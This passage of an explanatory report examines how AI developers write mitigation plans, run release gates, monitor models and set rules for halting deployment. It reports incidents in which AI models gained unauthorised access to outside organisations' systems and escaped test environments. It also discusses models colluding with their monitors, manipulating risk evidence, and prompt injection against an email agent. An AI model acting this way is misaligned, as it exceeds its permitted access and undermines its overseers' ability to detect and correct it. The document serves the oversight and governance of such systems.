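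| Trigger for withdrawal | More than 15 urgent patients rated too low in a month, or a death to which the assistant's rating contributed. Staff switch it off the same day and return to nurse-only triage |
| Sign-off | Medical director, 20 February; valid for 12 months |

The threshold for withdrawing the assistant, 15 errors a month, is based on the nurses' own error rate. The department sees about 500 urgent patients a month, and nurses working without the assistant make errors on 3% of them. Because the more urgent of the two ratings always applies, the assistant should not be able to raise the error rate above that level. If the rate does rise, the most likely explanation is that nurses are relying on the assistant and taking less care with their own ratings. Switching it off would then help if the nurses go back to working as they did before.

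The trigger for an investigation, more than 10 errors in a month, is more sensitive. If the true error rate stays at 1.1%, chance alone will exceed this limit about once every three years. If the rate doubles, just over half of all months will exceed it. A lower limit would catch problems sooner but would also waste more staff time on false alarms.

More patients over 75 are rated too low than the target allows, but fewer than under nurses alone, who rated 20 of the same 500 too low. The medical director could reasonably launch while the team tests the extra check, or exclude these patients until the test is finished. If the entry gave only the overall figure of 1.1%, she would not know she had this choice to make.

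Now compare a weak version of the same entry:

> Risk: inaccurate triage. Mitigation: the assistant is 96% accurate, staff receive training, and a clinician remains in the loop. Residual risk: low. Monitoring: ongoing. Owner: project team.

Even if every statement in the entry is true, 96% accuracy over 40,000 patients allows 1,600 errors. If all of them involved urgent patients, the assistant would miss 27% of the people who most need help. The entry doesn't identify the version or the patients in the test, and it doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. It also leaves out whether the clinician forms her own view before seeing the suggestion. Without a target, the director can't tell whether the assistant has passed, and without a trigger, nobody will know when to switch it off. The "project team" is also a poor owner because it will probably break up after the launch.

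### Judging the evidence for a mitigation

The triage test measured errors among ordinary patients, who are not trying to fool the assistant. Evidence about misuse is harder to interpret because attackers look for the cases that a test missed. If testers send a filter 300 randomly chosen dangerous requests and it blocks them all, the true failure rate for such requests is probably below 1%. But an attacker who finds one wording that gets past the filter can keep using it.

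A red-team result is therefore only as good as the effort behind it. A plan should record how many people took part, how long they worked, how skilled they were and how much they knew about the defences. If they found a weakness and the developer fixed it, different people should test the fix, since the original team may keep trying variations of its own attack. Anthropic wants its red team to be better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined. Meeting that goal would be more informative than a count of failed attacks.

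The most important figure for monitoring is the detection rate, the share of real incidents that the monitor catches. It is hard to measure because some incidents may never be found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The AI agent it used for the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered that set in August 2026 while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

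Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to test the search well. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic could better estimate the share it catches by planting a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

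A good detection rate also helps only where the monitor is running. A filter that blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it sees, but sees only 90% of the traffic, stops about 89% of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap it had missed for eleven months in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The commentary treats this as a retroactive downgrade of the company's protection against known chemical and biological weapons. Testing a filter's accuracy would not necessarily reveal such a gap, so someone also has to check which traffic reaches the filter.

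Developers often use several layers of defence so that one can catch what another misses. Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. In the triage example, the assistant with its software rule missed 3.2% of urgent patients and the nurses missed 3%. If these errors were independent, both would have missed about 2 of the 2,000 patients. But both missed the same 22, because some urgent patients have mild or unusual symptoms that make them hard for both nurses and software to identify. A plan should therefore report a test of all the layers together.

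AI developers face a worse version of this problem when they use one model to monitor another. If both come from the same company and had similar training, they may have the same blind spots, and a capable model might learn what its monitor overlooks. If a model proves able to undermine its safeguards, for example by colluding with the models that oversee it, OpenAI requires the argument for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations to the industry. Once models can automate research, it says, developers should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence for a risk assessment, because those systems might be doing much of the work behind it.

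### Anthropic's Risk Report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page example of such a plan. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. The *Risk Report* covers models including Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model, Model 2, which Anthropic's staff were using heavily to write software and generate training data.

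The section on misalignment is a safety case with eight numbered claims. Among other things, Anthropic argues that:

- its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not do much harm without anyone noticing
- the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low
- severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge is very unlikely
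- its defences would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts

Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe if a model had unknown, pervasive misalignment. Its argument that such misalignment is very unlikely is therefore particularly important. Anthropic bases this argument on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of how they behave. These types of evidence are not fully independent. If the company judged its earlier models safe using similar assessments, a way of hiding misalignment from those assessments would weaken the evidence from both the earlier models and the current models' behaviour.

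Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, without the wider access to the company that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Anthropic also checked the review before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to its feedback but did not change any conclusions.

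METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026. It thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk.

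That last criticism is the most serious, because a finding of "low" is weak evidence if the same methods might have produced it when the risk was high. METR's agreement therefore rests on its own judgement that the models could not yet do enough damage. This was a reasonable basis for July's models, but it becomes weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic partly acknowledges the problem in its list of limitations, which says that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that these capabilities may change suddenly as models grow. By the standard of the EU's code, stronger covert capabilities would be a condition under which the justification fails, and Anthropic should test for them before it relies on the same argument again.

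METR also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It based this on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record that month in answer to another critic, Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei listed the company's extensive reports among the steps it had taken for safety at a commercial cost. The defence has some merit, since METR could criticise the argument in such detail only because Anthropic had written it down and shared it. However, it does not address METR's doubts about whether the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

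The Risk Report also discloses lapses that a company might prefer to hide. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Mowshowitz's newsletter, describes several of them. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. In another, Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. These disclosures count in favour of the report's honesty, but they are also evidence about the mitigations. An approver who reads that staff have accidentally bypassed a safeguard should lower her estimate of how often it will work.

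An earlier review suggests that outside criticism can improve a document. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the report on Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. On 3 March 2026, three weeks after the original report, Anthropic sent METR a revised version, and METR expected it to update the public text to match.

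### What redaction hides

A public plan has to leave some details out, because a description of exactly which requests get past a biological weapons filter would help an attacker. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to comply with the law and to protect intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and, where it can, give a brief reason. It also shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

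METR had far better access for its next assessment, but more was redacted. *Anthropic gives six people at METR employee-level internal access* (Akinai, 2026, originally in Japanese) reports that in October Anthropic began giving a six-person METR team nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also provided hardware and workspace. Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can still redact confidential information.

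METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded in August that they had not, though with less confidence than before.

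Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help other developers move faster. This is partly a safety reason, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the risk, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it might not have produced agreement, but other researchers could have interpreted it themselves.

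METR could still tell readers what kinds of evidence it had relied on and which of them it could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took a similar approach. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Every external review should include such a statement so that readers can distinguish a report missing a few trade secrets from one whose main evidence they have to take on trust.

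Anthropic's policy requires external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the report is so heavily redacted that an outsider could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, can also request a review. Otherwise, Anthropic only aims to get one. This is a weak rule because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which METR questioned in November. A better rule would require external review whenever redactions are significant, since readers need help most when they cannot see the evidence.

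When a review takes place under this policy, the reviewer must assess whether the Risk Report has enough information, how rigorous its reasoning is, whether its redactions are justified, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

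Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. He cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's conditions might not, because they exclude family and partners but not friends.

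METR's reviews since Gyges wrote are some evidence against his charge that METR is too close to Anthropic, since a reviewer controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's evidence far from adequate. His point about authority is stronger, because METR can publish a criticism but cannot make Anthropic add a safeguard or withdraw a model, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even a perfectly independent reviewer would end up offering one opaque judgement about another. Companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that the field can develop standards by arguing over it. A standard format would also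 help. If every developer had to fill in the same items as the hospital did, including a target set in advance and a condition for withdrawal, outsiders could compare plans even when some details were missing.

Developers that sign the EU's code must give their Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only when one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A developer can keep a filter's weak points from attackers and competitors, but must still show them to officials whom it does not pay and who do not depend on it for access.

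## Who decides on release and how the gate is enforced

A mitigation plan protects people only if someone with the power to block the launch reads it beforehand. Some staff assemble the evidence, and others check it for weaknesses. An adviser or committee may then make a recommendation before one person or body decides. A board can sometimes overrule the decision.

### A release request at OpenAI

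Suppose OpenAI wants to launch a model that may have reached its High level for biology. Staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. If the group finds that the model has reached that level, it also reviews the Safeguards Report. It can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose changes, such as a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

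The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI records the group's conclusion and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive material. This helps staff notice if a launch goes ahead against the group's advice.

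Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A deadline would keep the group from blocking a launch by never reaching a conclusion, without letting leadership act before the group has seen the evidence. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so a member who objects too often could lose the seat. If the members disagree, the chair can settle the matter alone.

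In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Its newer governance framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's decision rules. It also makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland responsible for overseeing systemic risk under EU rules, but does not specify whether they could hold back a launch in Europe.

### The other developers' arrangements

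| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who challenges the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and, usually, trusted outsiders | Research or product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | The "appropriate governance function" |
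| What the board does | Can review and reverse a decision | Hears of a decision after approval, but must approve some Risk Reports itself | Oversees product and regulatory compliance | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework |
| Main record | The group's decision and reasons | Risk Report and internal feedback | Preparedness report, with the reasons for deployment | Residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at Critical levels |

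At Anthropic, a Risk Report needs approval from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. They also decide what the report means for development and deployment. Requiring both approvals seems to give the officer a veto, which OpenAI's advisers lack. But the policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, and the officer presumably depends on the chief executive for the job.

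Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report only after this approval. Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them, get it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may come too late to affect the current decision, though it can improve the next one. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

The board and the trust must approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This extra check is sensible, but the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so one of the two people seeking approval would probably judge whether the role was "major". In a similar situation, where another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards remain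 stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, but its framework does not require a board vote.

Meta says in one passage that either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model, and in another that deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Neither version provides an independent check at this level, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director and the two of them also assign the model's risk level.

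Before Google launches a model externally that has reached one of its capability levels, the "appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable. The framework does not identify this body. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes much of the framework but calls its governance section thin. It notes that Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may well have clear internal rules, but if a launch goes wrong, outsiders will not know whose judgement failed, and staff who read only the framework would not know whom to warn.

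### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft has a gate for uses of AI as well as for models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists three grounds for a Sensitive Uses review:

- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as a system that prioritises access to healthcare
- a risk of significant physical or psychological injury
- a possible restriction of human rights, such as cameras with image recognition that could discourage public assembly

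The review applies if the intended use or a foreseeable misuse meets one of these criteria. In an entry on the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft also describes "restricted" uses, which carry specific limits on development or deployment.

Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a Sensitive Uses review because it can act for its user. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in a web page or document that could take control of the agent. The product team then ran the tests and added safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. This division of labour is reasonable because the people who wanted to launch the product did not choose alone which risks to test. It would be stronger if someone else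 had also run the tests.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The reviews averaged about ten per working day, too many for senior executives to examine each one. The Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, holds quarterly oversight meetings. Specialists in the Office of Responsible AI and the product groups do most of the work. Microsoft describes the office's role in these reviews as oversight and guidance, which does not clearly include the power to refuse a release.

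### Sign-offs that software can check

Someone in a hurry can ignore a written rule, so an organisation can build the gate into its release software. In the previous section's example, the hospital's medical director approved version 2.3 of the triage assistant on 20 February for 12 months. Before sending any patient's details to the assistant, the hospital's software could check for an unexpired approval for that version and department. If the developer supplied version 2.4, or nobody renewed the approval, the software would not send the details and nurses would work without the assistant.

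Microsoft has built part of such a system. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes an internal workflow tool that brings together the requirements teams must document for a pre-release review. Employees now answer a few factual questions about their product, and the tool sends them to the relevant requirements. As with Canada's questionnaire, a wrong answer could lead to a lighter review. The factual questions and the quality checks Microsoft has added should reduce this risk.

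Controls that companies already use for security could also stop an engineer from releasing a model without a sign-off. For models at its High level, OpenAI requires staff to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its systems before deployment. It wants more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure, and it wants procedures for reversing them. In 2024 Anthropic planned to give staff only temporary access to model weights, and only after they stated a reason and a colleague approved.

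Software that enforces a release gate cannot verify that the approver read the mitigation plan. It also needs an emergency override for cases such as an urgent security fix. The software should record who used the override and why, and notify someone outside the launch team the same day. Otherwise, staff may start using it to get around ordinary delays.

### When an approval should lapse

An approval should lapse when the reasons for it no longer hold. The developers' rules are weaker than the hospital's automatic check. Google sends material updates to a safety case back to its governance function. OpenAI reassesses a model covered by EU law if something such as further training or a serious incident materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. Neither rule automatically suspends the old approval, so customers could keep using a model while the company works out whether it is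 still safe enough.

It matters who decides whether a change is "material". Meta presumes that a model keeps its risk level after a "non-material" modification, even one that improves its abilities in a dangerous field. Small changes can add up, so a company should compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, as Google does, and not just with the previous version.

OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This avoids paperwork on a model that is about to be replaced, but launches are often delayed, and the old model may stay in use after the new one arrives. The exemption should end if OpenAI has not released the new model by the planned date.

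### Staged releases, small trials and internal use

A staged release gives a product to a few people before everyone else. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. In May, it opened Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records and data from wearable devices, to selected American adults similar to those in its user research. Staging limits the harm from a mistake and can reveal problems that tests missed. But it works as a gate only if the dates aren't fixed in advance and someone has to approve each expansion based on the results of the previous stage.

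Small trials often get a lighter review. Google may skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The governance function must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous capability level. The exception is well designed because Google replaces the missing test with a pessimistic assumption.

Meta has a separate rule for "controlled deployments", such as A/B tests, in which a limited percentage of users try a new version. If the new model is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, Meta carries out a preliminary assessment. If it finds materially higher risk, it must add sufficient mitigations before going ahead. A limit on the number of users would be safer than a percentage, because one percent of a billion users is 10 million people, and Meta would not have vetted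 them as Google vets its trusted testers.

Internal deployment needs its own gate because it can begin without a launch. An engineer may start using a new model to write code weeks before anyone asks to release it, and by then the model may have access to the company's most sensitive systems. Google requires approval for high-risk internal use of models that have reached its levels for automated AI research or for stealth. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model at its High level for cybersecurity. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, but this commitment does not stop staff from using the model in the meantime.

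Meta regularly assesses the risk of catastrophe from internal use and gives the authorities a summary "as appropriate". For any of these rules to work as a gate, the company must define internal deployment in a way that staff can recognise. One workable definition would be the first time a model can change code or data outside its test environment.

### Staff reports and compliance reviews

If someone bypasses the gate, other employees are the most likely to know. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and offers more than one recipient, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not, so management cannot dismiss a complaint without the board knowing. Anthropic also promises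 not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In early 2026 it added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help an employee who is unsure and does not want to accuse a colleague.

Meta was still developing its reporting protocol when it published its framework in April 2026. Staff will be able to report confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect those who report in good faith. But every report will eventually reach the company's governance team and the two officials who approve launches, so an employee who believes one of these officials wrongly approved a launch would be reporting it to that same official. Even an anonymous report can reveal its author if only a few people knew the facts. Meta could fix this by sending complaints about either official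 to the board instead.

Compliance reviews can find breaches that nobody reported. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. Because the review covers only procedure, it could establish that the right people approved a Risk Report but not whether they should have. Google assesses its own compliance at least once a year. OpenAI assesses its governance framework every 12 months and must draw up a plan to correct any breach of the EU's code. Some laws also require outside audits.

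### Evidence that companies follow their own rules

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found a small number of shortfalls. Besides the test weaknesses described earlier, it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had also changed the tasks in an autonomy test without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage arguably required an update. Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk and said the delay had improved the tests.

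A three-day delay is trivial, and a company that reports one is probably checking its compliance fairly carefully. But Anthropic was judging its own conduct, and part of its remedy was to extend the deadline to six months. Even if the extension helped the tests, a company that can loosen each rule it breaks has a weak check on itself, because its compliance record will improve even if its behaviour doesn't. Anthropic also concluded it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

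A safeguard can be missing in practice even when a company has one on paper. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that agents had run without monitoring. Meta tries to prevent such lapses with a mandatory launch review that verifies that mitigations are in place. Someone has to repeat that check after launch, because a later software change could switch a mitigation off.

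Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, almost a quarter of them in the latest year, but these totals do not show how many launches the reviewers delayed, changed or refused. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies, but the count does not show whether they follow them. A survey that asked organisations whether they had a release gate would have a similar weakness, since a company could truthfully answer yes even if its gate had never stopped a release.

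An auditor could test whether a gate is enforced by picking 100 live AI systems at random and checking whether each has a dated approval that covers its current version and use. If all 100 did, the true share of systems without a valid approval would probably be below 3%. Companies could also publish how many requests they had refused or delayed at the gate, and how often the decider had gone against the adviser's recommendation. If deciders had never done so in several years, it could mean that executives respect their advisers or that advisers avoid saying no, and the number of refusals would help to show which.

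### Deciders who also answer for revenue

The main objection to these arrangements is that the people who approve a launch also want it to happen. A chief executive answers for sales, investors' expectations and often a launch date the company has already announced. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on it with three other directors. Fortune (2024) noted that his role could draw scrutiny after several safety leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, had accused the company of neglecting safety culture in favour of "shiny products".

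The threat of ruin gives executives a reason to avoid a catastrophe, but it may not make them careful enough, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that launching a month early would earn $200 million but add a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, so society would be better off if the company waited. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, and a rational executive who cared only about its long-term value would launch early.

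There are good reasons to require the chief executive's approval for a release, though they do not show that this approval should be enough. Someone has to weigh safety against everything else, and only a senior executive can hold back a launch, move engineers to a safeguard or pay for more tests. A safety officer with sole control of the gate would get the blame for a disaster but little credit for a useful product, and so might refuse too often. An executive who signs personally also cannot claim later that a committee made the decision.

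OpenAI has since made its board committee more independent. The committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI evaluation for the US government, is joining the committee. In his government role, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The foundation holds a large stake in the company, so its directors have a financial interest, but they do not have to meet a launch date. The remaining weakness is that the chief executive still makes the decisions that the committee reviews.

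Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it publishes safety goals partly to make sure the work gets done. Its recommendations for the industry go further and suggest that third parties should decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. That would address the conflict of interest most directly, but the third parties would need expertise, access and the authority to refuse.

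A company could do much of this now by requiring two approvals for its most dangerous models, one from the chief executive and one from a board committee whose members have no role in sales or product launches. The committee, rather than the chief executive, should appoint the safety advisers and see their recommendation before the launch. This would sometimes delay a launch by a few days, and the committee would have to be ready to meet at short notice. Anthropic already requires its board's approval when marginal risk plays a major role, so board approval is evidently practical. For routine updates and low-risk products, where a mistake is easy to reverse, one accountable executive is probably enough.

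## Rules for halting deployment or development

A release gate applies only when someone asks to release a system, but a model can also become too dangerous during training or when already in use. Organisations therefore need stop rules, which state in advance when deployment or development must halt. A complete stop rule also states what evidence would allow either to resume. Otherwise, a company under commercial pressure could restart as soon as public attention faded.

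### Four kinds of stop

An organisation can refuse a release, restrict it to certain users or functions, withdraw a system already in use, or pause the development of a model. Suppose a developer has a model that can help with laboratory biology and is training a more capable successor. For this example, the table lists suggested evidence for triggering each measure and suggested conditions for ending it. The figures are invented.

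| Stop | Evidence that should trigger it | Evidence that should allow a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the release | The developer cannot show that residual risk meets its acceptance criteria. For example, its filter stops 80% of dangerous requests, and the criterion is 95% | People who did not build the improved filter test it, and it meets the same criterion |
| Restrict the release | The risk is acceptable for some users or functions but not for others. For example, vetted laboratories can use the model safely, but the public cannot | Tests that cover the users or functions the developer wants to add |
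| Withdraw the system | The reason for approving it no longer holds. For example, a way around the filter is spreading online | The developer has fixed the cause, checked for similar weaknesses and looked for harm that has already happened |
| Pause development | The model is dangerous even without a release. For example, the successor breaks out of its test environment | The developer can contain and monitor the model, both as it is now and as it is likely to be by the next test |

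Refusing a release should require less evidence than any other decision to halt. No customer depends on the model yet, and the developer must show that the risk is acceptable, so an inconclusive test is reason enough to wait. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, refusal is also the last effective way to halt deployment, because nobody can withdraw the copies afterwards.

Restricting access to a model preserves some of its benefits, but a developer can easily mistake safe use under the restriction for evidence that the restriction can be lifted. If 200 vetted laboratories use the model for a year without misusing it, the developer learns very little about what a million anonymous users would do.

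Withdrawing a deployed system is harder because losing it suddenly can also cause harm. The hospital in the triage example could switch off its assistant the same day because its nurses could work without it, but an organisation with no fallback would hesitate. If the evidence is unclear, the developer can restrict the system first, for example by blocking all questions about biology, and investigate afterwards.

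Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review the safeguards. The framework sets no deadline for this review and does not require OpenAI to limit the model in the meantime.

OpenAI has a better rule for its own research. Since August 2026 it has monitored its most capable models during training and testing for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so any remaining doubt leads to a pause. However, OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out, and the total delay is still long for software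 that works quickly.

Pausing development makes sense when development itself is dangerous, for example because someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could take harmful actions by itself. If the only danger comes from public use, refusing the release gives the same protection with less disruption. Recent events have strengthened the case for pausing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes increased scrutiny of OpenAI and other developers after their models escaped safeguards and test environments.

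Pauses also vary in how much of a company's work they cover. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case which work could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

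On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's largest planned run of this training was still on hold. The company wanted smaller runs to provide more evidence that its models behaved as intended and that its safeguards worked. Tying the restart to evidence is better than tying it to a date, but OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met its condition.

### What the written rules require

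The main stop rules differ in what triggers them and in how a developer can start again.

| Rule | Trigger | What stops | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Mitigations cannot keep risk below the company's threshold | Development and deployment | Risk below the threshold |
| EU code, Measure 4.2 (2025) | The developer has not found the risk acceptable, or can foresee that it soon won't be | Development, release or use | Mitigations, and a new round of risk assessment |
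| OpenAI (2025) | A model reaches the Critical level | Further development | OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| Meta's first framework (2025) | Critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Development | Mitigation of the risk |
| Meta's second framework (2026) | Critical risk | Development, unless Meta finds the risk acceptable | Safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

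At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for competition.

The companies set the thresholds themselves, however, and METR (2025) observed that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. A company with a high or vague threshold may never have to stop. It can also delay stopping by arguing that it is still working on mitigations, since it is hard to prove that none could succeed. A better rule would require a company to stop until it has mitigations that work.

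Measure 4.2 of the EU's code comes close to this. A developer that signs the code may proceed only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If it hasn't, it must take measures before going ahead. As necessary, these include keeping the model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it. The developer must also add mitigations and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. This is the best restart condition of the five because a fix for one problem can create another, and a full reassessment has a chance of finding it. The main weakness is that the developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. (The European Commission's power to stop a model comes from the AI Act, not from the code.)

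OpenAI has the bluntest rule, which is that it must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This condition alone requires only a written standard, but the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI would need both. Still, a company that writes the standard during a halt has a strong incentive to write one it can quickly meet. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises even the existing High standard for being unclear about how much assurance is enough.

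OpenAI's first use of the rule, for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, shows how much room the wording leaves for interpretation. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It introduced stricter security controls and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet them, rather than halting all work on the model.

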